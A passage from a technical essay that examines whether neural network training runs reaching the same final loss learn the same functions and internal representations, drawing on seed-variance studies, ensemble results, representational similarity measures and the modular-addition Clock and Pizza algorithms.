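Baherwani and colleagues give another example of networks for which a good solution exists but is hard to find. They trained small transformers on sequences of random bits followed by further bits, each computed from a few of the random ones. The network's attention layer has to learn which earlier bits matter for each later one. During training, the loss went through long plateaus and sudden drops. When they added a bias towards the right bits, the networks learned the task smoothly and almost at once. So the plateaus came from the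 difficulty of finding the right attention pattern, not from a lack of good solutions.

### The floor set by the data

Final losses can match for reasons that involve neither a goal nor an abundance of solutions. One is that part of the loss comes from the data and is the same for every model. The random bits in the task of Baherwani and colleagues are a clean example. A typical sequence has 32 bits, of which the first 16 are random. No model can predict a random bit, and each one adds a loss of ln 2. The first bit has nothing before it and doesn't count, so the average loss can't be lower than

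$$\tfrac{15}{32}\ln 2 \approx 0.325$$

Every run that fully learns the task ends at about this value. These runs would match even if there were only one solution, as with the one-parameter model fitted to two conflicting targets. Runs that learn nothing also match, at about 0.67, the loss from guessing every bit. With longer sequences, the networks could not learn some versions of the task at all.

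Natural text also contains uncertainty that no model can remove, which is why the formulas of Kim et al. and Ghorbani et al. include a constant term. Kim et al. estimate this constant at 3.43, out of a total loss of about 3.60 that their formula predicts for a 300-million-parameter model.

Language model runs end above the floor, so the floor can't fully explain why their final losses match. A full explanation must also cover why the runs all end about the same distance above it.

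### The shared budget

Another common cause is that all the runs in a comparison receive the same amount of training. Suppose two runs minimize the loss $(\theta-3)^2$, one starting at 0 and the other at 6, so that both begin with a loss of 9. With a step size of 0.01, each step covers 2% of the remaining distance. After ten steps, both runs have a loss of about 6.0. The losses match exactly, although neither run is near the minimum and both losses would keep falling with more training, to about 4.0 after twenty steps.

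Real runs usually end much closer to a minimum than this, but many of them also stop because the budget runs out. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the step size falls to zero by the last step, so the parameters stop moving whether or not the gradient has vanished. The end of such a run is not a resting state in Bertalanffy's sense, because a longer schedule would have taken the parameters somewhere else.

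More training can even increase loss on held-out text. Kim and colleagues found that, with standard settings, runs with too many passes through the data ended with a lower training loss but a higher held-out loss. They chose the number of passes that gave the lowest held-out loss. If low held-out loss is the supposed goal, the runs stopped near it because the researchers chose when to stop them.

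The training budget also affects which seeds count as failures. Baherwani and colleagues found that seeds learned the same ability at very different points in training, and on average earlier in larger models. A small model that had not learned to continue a repeated sequence by step 143,000 might have learned it later. In their task with random bits, seeds also learned the parts in different orders and at different times. Each part learned lowers the average loss by about 0.02, so runs could differ by several times that amount halfway through training and still reach the same final loss.

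Reducing the step size also makes final losses agree more closely because it reduces the effect of random errors in the gradient. Suppose that on the loss $(\theta-3)^2$ each gradient contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter keeps jittering around 3, and the final losses of different runs have a standard deviation of about 0.16. After enough steps at a step size of 0.001, this falls to about 0.0014. In real networks, the effects of earlier noise do not disappear so completely, and the runs of Kim and colleagues still differed by 0.008 after their step sizes had fallen to zero.

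*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* shows how much of a loss curve depends on the budget and the schedule. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters on images and chess games, giving each size roughly the amount of data that makes the best use of compute. They subtracted the estimated loss floor from each curve, divided the remaining loss by its final value, and divided the compute used so far by the total. After this rescaling, the curves for all sizes were nearly identical.

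For runs with a constant step size, they explain this with a formula in which the loss is

$$L = L_0 + t^{-\mu} + p^{-\nu}$$

where $L_0$ is the floor, $t$ is the amount of data used so far, $p$ is the number of parameters, and $\mu$ and $\nu$ are positive constants. Making the best use of computing keeps the last two terms in a fixed ratio at the end of training. Suppose both constants are ½, so that the terms are equal at the end. A quarter of the way through training, the term for data is twice its final size and the term for parameters is unchanged. The excess is then 1.5 times its final value in every model, large or small.

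When the step size fell to zero, the rescaled loss curves of models of different sizes agreed more closely late in training than the original curves of a single size did across seeds. The rescaling accounts for part of this agreement. Qiu and colleagues divide each curve by that run's own final excess loss, so every curve ends at exactly 1 and much of the difference between seeds cancels out. The result is therefore evidence that runs share the shape of their descent, but only weak evidence about how closely their final losses match.

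An abundance of solutions alone does not easily explain the shape of the curves, because they agree long before training ends, while the loss is still well above its floor. The shape fits better with the idea that model size, data and schedule largely determine how fast the loss falls. The curves no longer agreed when Qiu and colleagues gave larger models too much data or did not adjust the step size properly to network width. In the step-size experiment, the smaller networks had nearly identical final losses with either setting, even though their rescaled curves differed.

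## Do runs with the same loss learn the same function?

A model with two parameters computes $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its only training example has the input (1, 1) and the target 1, so the loss is zero whenever the parameters add up to 1. Both inputs are 1, so both parameters get the same gradient, and gradient descent never changes the difference between the parameters. A run that starts with parameters (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), and one that starts with (1, −1) ends at (1.5, −0.5).

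| Input | First run's output | Second run's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training example | 1 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0.9) | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The runs agree on every input whose two numbers are equal, including inputs they never trained on. On any other input, their outputs differ by the gap between the two numbers. If the held-out examples also all had equal numbers, the runs would have the same held-out loss, and comparing losses would not reveal that they had learned different functions.

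More data could remove the difference between the runs. A second training example with input (1, 0) and target 0.5 would leave (0.5, 0.5) as the only solution. The update rule could also remove the difference. Weight decay shrinks the gap between each run's two parameters towards zero, so a small amount would bring both runs very close to (0.5, 0.5) on the original data. If real runs turn out to share a function, either cause could be responsible.

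### Less alike while improving

The function a language model learns maps each context to a probability for every possible next token. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose two models both give that token a probability of 0.5, but one gives 0.4 and 0.1 to two wrong tokens and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Both have a loss of 0.69 on this token, although they rank the two wrong tokens in opposite order.

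The usual measure of such differences is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

where $p(s)$ and $p'(s)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to token $s$. It is zero only if the models agree on every token, and in this example it is 0.42.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, averaged this divergence over pairs of seeds and over contexts from a held-out sample of 4,662 tokens. They used five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, with checkpoints from the start of training to step 128,000, and found four phases.

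1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probabilities, and the divergence hardly changes.
2. Between about steps 16 and 256, the seeds become much more alike as they all learn how common each token is.
3. Between about steps 256 and 2,000, they become much less alike as they start to use context.
4. After that they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster.

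The loss fell throughout, including the third phase, so the models were getting closer to the true distribution of text while moving away from one another. For example, suppose that in each of two contexts, two models both give the right word a probability of 0.1 and the same wrong word 0.9. The first model then learns to give the right word 0.9 in the first context, and the second model learns to do so in the second context. Each model's average loss falls from 2.30 to 1.20, but the average divergence between them rises from 0 to 1.76. Once each has learned the other context too, the loss is 0.11 and the divergence is zero again. Something similar may happen in real training, since Baherwani and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds learn the same ability at very different times.

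The fourth phase begins around when models start to benefit from long contexts. Fehlauer and colleagues connect this with induction heads, parts of the attention layers that continue repeated patterns, and suggest that these heads may stabilise training. The only evidence for this is that the two changes coincide.

In the smallest models, the divergence mostly levels off in the fourth phase and ends at about its starting value. The researchers conclude that these models do not converge to a shared solution. Untrained models are fairly similar because they all guess almost evenly, but the trained models still differ by about as much after learning a great deal.

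Agreement between seeds also depends on the token. Seeds end up fairly close on frequent tokens, but on rare ones they finish further apart than they were before training. They agree better on function words, such as determiners and pronouns, than on nouns, adjectives and verbs. In the 410-million-parameter models, predictions of nouns end no closer than they began. Agreement is strongest on tokens that are very easy for the finished model to predict. In Fehlauer and colleagues' examples, the fragment "ptions", which presumably completed a word already begun, has a divergence of 0.013, while "LEY" has a divergence of 2.87.

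They also found the last two phases in MultiBERT, a set of models that fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. But their text sample was small and entirely in English, and the step size was still rising during the early phases, which may have affected the pattern. Their five seeds include seed 3, one of the two outliers at the largest size. It belongs to four of the ten possible pairs, so the results for that size may overstate how much ordinary runs differ.

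### How far apart are the finished models?

Van der Wal and colleagues compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement with seed 0 peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. If a test has four options and models choose each equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

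If real accuracy is near 60%, this is more agreement than equal accuracy alone would produce. Two models that each answer 60% of the questions correctly, with independent errors spread evenly over the wrong options, would give the same answer 41% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.22. Each model's answers also kept getting closer to its own final answers until the end of training, even though agreement between seeds had stopped improving, so the runs were settling on partly different answers.

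Kappa stays flat while the divergence between larger models falls. The two measures can differ because kappa depends only on the option each model chooses. Two models that favour different options by 51% to 49% assign almost the same probabilities but give different answers.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compares the differences between seeds with those from other changes. It estimates divergences from the log-probabilities that models assign to 10,000 texts, leaving out the two outlier seeds. The last four rows of the table give medians.

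| What differs | Divergence in bits per byte of text |
|---|---|
| 1,000 steps of one run, late in training | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| The seed, at 410 million parameters | about 0.1 |
| The size of the Pythia model | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task | 0.40 |
| Storing the parameters with only 8 bits each | 0.44 |
| Two random models of the same type | 0.95 |
| Two random models of any type | 2.2 |

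On this scale, changing the seed has less effect than compressing a finished model, and engineers often compress a model without considering the result a new one. The comparison is loose because the fine-tuning and compression figures come from other models.

But the average text in the sample has 972 bytes, so an estimated difference of 0.1 bits per byte adds up to about 97 bits. If the estimate also holds for text that the models write themselves, a passage of that length would typically be about $2^{97}$ times as probable under the model that wrote it as under a model trained from another seed, and one paragraph would be enough to tell which model wrote it.

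The gap between seeds also seems to be larger than drift within each run would explain. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance the parameters had travelled grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. For the 410-million-parameter model, the divergence of the outputs from those of the starting checkpoint grew only as the number of steps to the power 0.15, so ten times as many steps increased it by a factor of about 1.4. Kishino and colleagues suggest that this is because many parameter settings give the same function. A run's outputs have therefore nearly stopped changing while its parameters still drift, and those outputs still differ from the outputs of other seeds.

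### What averaging reveals

Averaging the predictions of several models can show that they differ even when their losses match. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 on one prediction and 0.4 on the next, and another model gives it 0.4 and then 0.9. Each has an average loss of 0.51. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.65 both times, for a loss of 0.43. If the two models were identical, averaging would leave the loss at 0.51.

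This method misses disagreements about wrong tokens. The two models that gave 0.4 and 0.1 to the wrong tokens in opposite order would gain nothing from it, because both gave the right token 0.5. Kim and colleagues instead average the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the models' probabilities for each token and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If $Z$ is their sum before rescaling, the combined probability $q(s)$ of a token satisfies

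$$\ln q(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\ln p_i(s) - \ln Z$$

for $K$ models. Whichever token comes next, the combined loss is the average of the separate losses plus $\ln Z$. Since $Z$ is less than 1 unless all the models agree on every token, any disagreement lowers the loss. The two models that disagreed only about wrong tokens would go from 0.69 to 0.59. The improvement, $-\ln Z$, is exactly the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the combined model to its members, so the ensemble gains of Kim and colleagues measure how much the learned functions differ.

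Their best single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, and they estimate that combining ever more models trained with the same settings would lower the loss to 3.34. That reduction of 0.23 is about 28 times the standard deviation of the loss across single runs (0.0082). Combining just three models brought the loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size.

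Kim and colleagues got a still larger gain by halving the weight decay and doubling the number of passes through the data. A single model's loss rose to 3.71, but eight models together reached 3.32. These settings presumably let the runs differ more in what they fit, which agrees with the two-parameter model, where weight decay removes the difference between runs.

Changing only the starting parameters or only the data order produced most of the benefit, and the data order helped slightly more. So runs that start with identical parameters can also end with different functions. But ten models trained jointly as one system improved the loss by only 0.02 over a single model. Kim and colleagues cite Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that the data contain many useful features and each independently trained model happens to learn only some of them.

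These models trained on only 200 million tokens, repeated up to 32 times, so the data may have constrained what they learned unusually little. But the Pythia models, which saw far more text per parameter, may not be much more alike. The divergence that Kishino and colleagues found is roughly 0.28 per token in the units used here, assuming about four bytes per token. For small differences, the gain from a large ensemble is about half the divergence between two members, so it would be about 0.14. This conversion between different datasets is rough, but the estimated gain is well above the spread in final loss.

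### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (2023) supports a more reassuring reading, that the differences between runs hardly affect their quality. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With full-length training, the runs averaged 94.42% accuracy on 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, though some scored above 95%.

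Jordan split the test images in half to check whether the lucky seeds were better overall. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. The lucky seeds had apparently got more of those particular images right without learning a more accurate function.

The errors on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these errors were independent, 22.0% of the runs should have got both right, and 21.8% did. If errors on all the images were independent, the standard deviation in accuracy would be 0.145 points. The observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and subtracting the variances gives an estimated real spread in accuracy of only about 0.03 points.

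This is good evidence that the runs have the same accuracy, but not that they learned the same function. If they had, they would all have made the same mistakes, but two randomly chosen runs would differ about 46% of the time in whether they got the first of those images right.

Jordan links the errors to a property called class-wise calibration. If 30% of runs call an image a cat, then about 30% of such images are cats. Suppose there are only two classes, and a fraction $q$ of runs call each image in some group a cat. A random run is wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$, since it can call a non-cat a cat or miss a real one. Two random runs disagree with the same probability. So each run disagrees with another run about as often as it disagrees with the correct label, and runs have no extra tendency to make the same mistakes. Earlier experiments had found roughly this match between disagreement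 and error.

The real spread between runs was larger in two cases. The first was unstable fine-tuning, where it was an estimated 2.08 points for a large version of the language model BERT, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. The second was test data unlike the training data. The real spread was 0.034 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but 0.257 when the same networks classified sketches. Jordan did not know why. The two-parameter model shows one way it could happen, since its runs agree on inputs similar to the training example but differ more as inputs become less similar.

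In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) argue that accuracy and even the rate of disagreement reflect only a classifier's final decisions. They instead compare how strongly it prefers one class over the other, and measure how much of the output distribution they must discount before a run resembles the average run. They report that this detects differences that accuracy misses. However, the test pools the outputs for all the images. A model with outputs of 2 and −1 on two images would look the same as one with −1 and 2, so even a perfect match would not establish that two runs had learned the same function.

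### Equal pretraining loss, unequal results later

Pretraining loss does not fully determine how well a model does on other tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that, at the same pretraining loss, larger language models did better on later tasks than smaller ones, and models trained in the ordinary way did better than models trained adversarially. These comparisons changed the model size or the training method, not just the seed, so they do not measure how much seeds matter.

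Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, got a similar result by changing the optimizer. Pretraining data come from many sources, such as web pages, code and mathematics. A model can reach a low average loss with parameters that are far from the best ones for each source, or with parameters that are close to all of them. Their optimizer favours parameters close to all of them by encouraging the gradients for different sources to point the same way. They tested it on models with 130 million to 3 billion parameters. At the largest size, the pretraining loss was nearly unchanged, but the loss on other kinds of text fell by 0.012 and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 15%. The data and network were the same, so the update rule must have helped determine which function the model learned.

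The clearest case in which only the seed varies is small and artificial. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training question used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the test questions mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the test questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 across the models.

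Pretraining loss explained only 17% of the variation in this accuracy. Two of the 27 runs with the lowest losses were among the 15 that generalized best, about as many as expected by chance. A 5% band is wide for language-model seeds, but accuracy still varied when Yang and Park matched the losses as closely as they could. Most models did well on new questions of the kind they had trained on, with a median accuracy of 0.89, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference either.

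However, fine-tuning changes the networks, so two networks that had the same outputs beforehand could still produce different results afterward if they respond differently to more training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that seeds matter for later use than that the networks had learned different functions by the end of pretraining.

### What plasticity towards a function would require

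Untrained language models all make nearly the same predictions, so by Kodaj's rule, different seeds don't provide varied starting points for the function, just as they don't for the loss. A better experiment would first train several copies of a network on different texts until their predictions differed widely, then train them all on the same text and test whether their predictions converged.

High agreement between seeds would suggest goal-directed training only if the shared function also achieves a low loss. The PolyPythias seeds are most alike around step 256, when they have learned little more than how common each token is. Judged by agreement alone, training would look most goal-directed at that point, even though the models still predict text very poorly.

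Near the lowest possible loss, the two requirements come together. Averaged over all text, a language model's loss is

$$L = H + \mathrm{KL}(\text{true distribution}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty in the text itself and the divergence is averaged over contexts. If two models both reach $H$, they must give the same probabilities in every context that occurs in the text. Above that floor, equal losses mean only that the models are equally far from the truth. Two towns can both be ten kilometres from a city and be neighbours, or be twenty kilometres apart on opposite sides of it. Larger models get closer to the floor, which may be why their seeds draw together late in training while those of the smallest models do not.

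In language models of up to 410 million parameters, there is good evidence that runs learn the same function for common and easily predicted tokens. The evidence is poor for rare words and many nouns, even at 410 million parameters. In the image experiments, runs have about the same accuracy on familiar kinds of input but make different mistakes, and their accuracy varies more on unfamiliar kinds. Runs therefore agree most where the training data constrain the output most, and the data alone may explain that agreement.

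It is unclear whether much larger models agree on the harder cases. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs with seven billion parameters each, but the checkpoints needed to compare their outputs in this way were not public.

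## Do runs with the same loss form the same internal representations?

Two networks can have exactly the same function and still encode their inputs differently. Take a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Its first weight matrix, $W_1$, turns an input $x$ into the hidden activations $h=W_1x$, and its second, $W_2$, turns those into the output. Now pick any invertible matrix $Q$, replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$, and replace $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$. The output is then

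$$W_2Q^{-1}QW_1x = W_2W_1x$$

which is the same as before for every possible input. But the hidden activations have changed from $h$ to $Qh$.

Suppose both weight matrices are the identity, so the network copies its input, and let $Q$ multiply the first hidden unit by 10 and the second by 0.1.

| Input | Hidden activations, original | Hidden activations, rescaled | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
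| A | (1, 1) | (10, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (2, 1) | (20, 0.1) | (2, 1) |
| C | (1, 3) | (10, 0.3) | (1, 3) |

In the original network, A is 1 away from B and 2 away from C. In the rescaled network, A is 10 away from B and 0.2 away from C, so its nearest neighbour changes from B to C. We could not detect this change by comparing losses or outputs on any data.

### How to compare two representations

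Researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare the activations, but they first have to decide which differences to ignore. Four common methods give quite different results for the two networks above. The three numerical scores have a maximum of 1.

| Method | Differences it ignores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Any invertible linear map | 1 |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Rotations, reflections and overall scale | 0.46 |
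| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that leaves each input's nearest neighbours the same | 0.67 |
| Linear probes, one for each network | Anything a retrained linear classifier can undo | Equal accuracy |

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, give the nearest-neighbour score as

$$S(X,Y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^X(i)\cap N_k^Y(i)|}{k}$$

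where $n$ is the number of inputs and $N_k^X(i)$ is the set of the $k$ inputs closest to input $i$ in network $X$. With $k=1$, B and C both keep A as their nearest neighbour, but A switches from B to C, so the score is 2/3.

That is barely better than chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove that two unrelated representations score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is 1/2 here. The perfect CCA score also means little with only three inputs, since a linear map and a shift can turn any triangle into any other. Larger comparisons can have the same weakness. The same paper shows that the chance level of CKA rises with the ratio of hidden units to inputs, so wide networks can look similar even if they have nothing in common.

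Whether different seeds converge therefore depends partly on the method used to compare them. CCA is suited to finding what information the next layer could use, because that layer can undo any invertible linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Kornblith and others for ignoring only rotations and reflections, partly because these do not affect how gradient descent proceeds.

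One could try to choose between measures by checking which best tracks behaviour. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes a benchmark, ReSi, that does this with models that differ only in their seed. It compares the similarity of each pair's last hidden layers with the differences in their accuracy and in their individual predictions. However, the original and rescaled networks have identical outputs, so a measure that correctly distinguished them would do worse on such a test than one that missed the difference.

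### Does the function determine the representation?

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every lowest-loss solution of a linear network with one hidden layer. They assume squared error and a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, but nothing about the structure of the data or how training reaches a solution. They describe a representation by its similarity matrix, which lists the inner product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. Rotating the hidden layer leaves this matrix unchanged.

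In most solutions, the similarity matrix can take almost any form. Braun and colleagues, for example, chose a solution in which the hidden activations for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant. The exceptions are solutions that minimise either the total size of the two weight matrices or the total size of the hidden activations and the output weights. Within each of these two kinds, the training data alone determine the similarity matrix, so all seeds that reached the same kind of solution would have the same matrix.

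Nothing about the function favours these compact solutions. Performance on new data and resistance to noise in the inputs both depend only on the product $W_2W_1$, which the rescaling leaves alone. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the part of the extra loss that depends on the choice of solution is proportional to

$$\|W_1X\|^2+\|W_2\|^2$$

where $X$ contains all the inputs and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. For the inputs A, B and C, this is 19 in the original network and about 700 in the rescaled one. Two networks with the same function can therefore differ greatly in how well they tolerate small errors in their weights.

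Braun and colleagues checked whether nonlinear networks have similar freedom. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until they formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same label for every training image. Keeping the labels is a weaker condition than keeping the function, but changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding hidden units with no outgoing weight, could also keep the task's structure from showing in the similarity matrix. Most of these changes made the network more sensitive to noise in its weights.

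Nielsen and colleagues studied a case in which the function does determine the representation, at least in the last layer. Many classifiers and language models compute the probability of an output $y$ for an input $x$ as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

where $f(x)$ is the last-layer representation of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector for the output. Suppose that two such models assign exactly the same probabilities everywhere, and that the vectors in one of them vary in every available direction. Then one model's representations are an invertible linear map of the other's. A language model may have 50,000 possible tokens but only a few thousand numbers in its last layer, so its outputs contain enough information to determine those numbers up to such a map. The hidden layer that Braun and colleagues analysed can contain information that never affects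 the output.

The theorem requires exact equality, which trained models never quite reach. Suppose two classifiers both give "cat" a probability of 0.999 for the same photograph. One gives "dog" 0.0009 and "truck" 0.0001, and the other does the reverse. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is only 0.0018 because it gives little weight to unlikely outputs. But the representation depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, and those for "dog" and "truck" each differ by 2.2 between the two classifiers.

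Nielsen and colleagues proved that a small divergence between two models' output distributions does not guarantee similar representations. In the pairs of models they constructed, lengthening the output vectors reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean CCA score of the representations stayed near 0.001. If each input in the data has only one correct label, two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to zero loss and still have very different representations. Text does not meet that condition, but the result about small divergences still applies to language models.

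They also propose a distance between output distributions that counts differences in unlikely outputs. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ and the representation has $M$ dimensions, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. With 1,000 dimensions, this guarantee is useful only if the distance is below 0.0005. With two dimensions, the limit is 0.25, and even their own two-dimensional image classifiers far exceeded it. Two of them had a distance of about 1.55.

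Those two classifiers had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a CCA score of only 0.55. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. The divergence between their outputs was more than 1.1, so they had learned different functions and are not an example of the same function with different representations. Squeezing ten classes into two dimensions may have made such swaps more likely than in ordinary networks. In a separate experiment with artificial data and twenty seeds, wider networks had more similar representations.

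### Evidence from different seeds

Older studies of image networks found considerable agreement between seeds. A short survey in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) reports that networks with different seeds use similar subspaces for their representations, but with different coordinates. Individual features in convolutional networks also match one to one, but only partly, which is possible because networks can share a subspace and still use different axes within it.

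van der Wal and colleagues tested the PolyPythias language models with probes for seven tasks, including identifying parts of speech, working out which expressions refer to the same thing, and classifying sentiment. A flexible enough probe can learn to extract correct labels even from random activations, so they penalised complicated probes. They then compared how compactly a probe could encode the labels using a trained model with how compactly it could do so using an untrained one.

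Accuracy and compactness scores began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000, although some smaller models changed more after that. The course of learning was very similar across model sizes, with correlations of 0.99 for accuracy and 0.98 for compactness. The researchers conclude that token representations remain similar across seeds.

The probes support only the narrower conclusion that the same linguistic information is about equally easy to extract from models with different seeds. Each model had its own probe, and separate probes would also be equally accurate on the original and rescaled networks. The study measured angles between subspaces at successive checkpoints of the same run, not across seeds. Those angles fell to about 20° by the end of training and roughly followed the step size, so the representations may have settled partly because the updates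 became smaller.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which paired networks had different training histories and then received the same further training. In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy within 10,000 further updates. When they did, a score for the remaining effect of history on two of the layers was still 0.139 (95% interval 0.127 to 0.153). After 10,000 updates, average accuracy was 98.6% for one history and 98.5% for the other, and the score across all pairs was 0.153. The networks still disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions, so the comparison does not isolate differences in representation from differences in function. It does show that the networks reached equal performance well before their representations matched, if they ever would have.

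Two analyses of the same network can differ because they used different random seeds. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites evidence that autoencoders with different seeds share only some of their features, and that the unmatched ones tend to fall within recurring subspaces. Two autoencoders can therefore find the same subspace but divide it into different features, so a mismatch between features is weak evidence that the networks under study have different representations.

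### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Much of the recent interest in shared representations comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). Huh, Cheung and colleagues reported that as vision and language models get larger, the two kinds of model measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways, even though one trains on images and the other on text. They proposed that representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that were true of such different models, we would expect it of two seeds of one model as well.

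Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 pairs of images and texts and 204 pairs of models. Larger models tend to be wider, which raises some of the similarity scores expected by chance. They also have more layers, and since researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, having more layers to compare makes a high score by chance more likely. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled one model's inputs so that images no longer matched their texts, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

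After this correction, much of the trend in the global measures disappeared. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to one another but not on the distances between them, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

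According to You and colleagues, this comparison mixes up two differences. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They therefore added a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items, then counted how many links two models shared. Agreement on these links also tended to increase with model capacity.

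They then gave each shared link a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\ln D_X-\ln D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. A 1% difference in length gives a weight of 0.99 if $\tau=1$ but only 0.37 if $\tau=0.01$. As they reduced the tolerance, the scores fell and the trend with capacity flattened, for both nearest neighbours and the global links. So the better models seem to share a pattern of relations both near and far, but not a common set of distances.

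*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) extends the idea to networks that predict how an environment will change, and finds some support, with limits that depend on architecture. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the philosophical claim, arguing that the statistical model Huh and colleagues describe is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the apparent alignment may come from spurious correlations. Shuffling the inputs controls for chance agreement, but not for agreement between two models that have learned the same spurious correlation from their data.

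### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers often use modular addition as a test case because they can work out how a small network does it. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work found networks that place each number at an angle on a circle and add the angles, a method that became known as the Clock algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that similar networks often use another method, the Pizza algorithm.

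*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out the steps of the Pizza algorithm.

1. Place the two numbers $a$ and $b$ on a circle, at the angles $ka$ and $kb$.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7.
3. Double the angle. Twice 7 is 14, which is 2 on the clock.
4. Give each possible answer $c$ a score according to how close it is to that direction.

The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart the points are. With a single frequency $k$, the scores are

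$$\text{Clock: } \cos(k(a+b-c))\qquad \text{Pizza: } |\cos(k(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

For 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock, the extra factor is 0.87. For 9 and 3 it is zero, because their midpoint is the centre of the clock and has no direction. Using several frequencies reduces this problem. On a clock with 59 hours, numbers 29 apart have a factor of 0.03 at the lowest frequency, but 0.999 at twice that frequency.

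This is good evidence that networks can solve one task by different internal methods, but weaker evidence about the effect of seeds. *The Clock and the Pizza* found sharp switches between the algorithms as network width and attention strength varied, both of which are design choices. The two algorithms also don't compute quite the same function. They choose the same answers when they work, but the Pizza algorithm's scores, and so its confidence, depend on the difference between the two numbers, unlike the Clock's.

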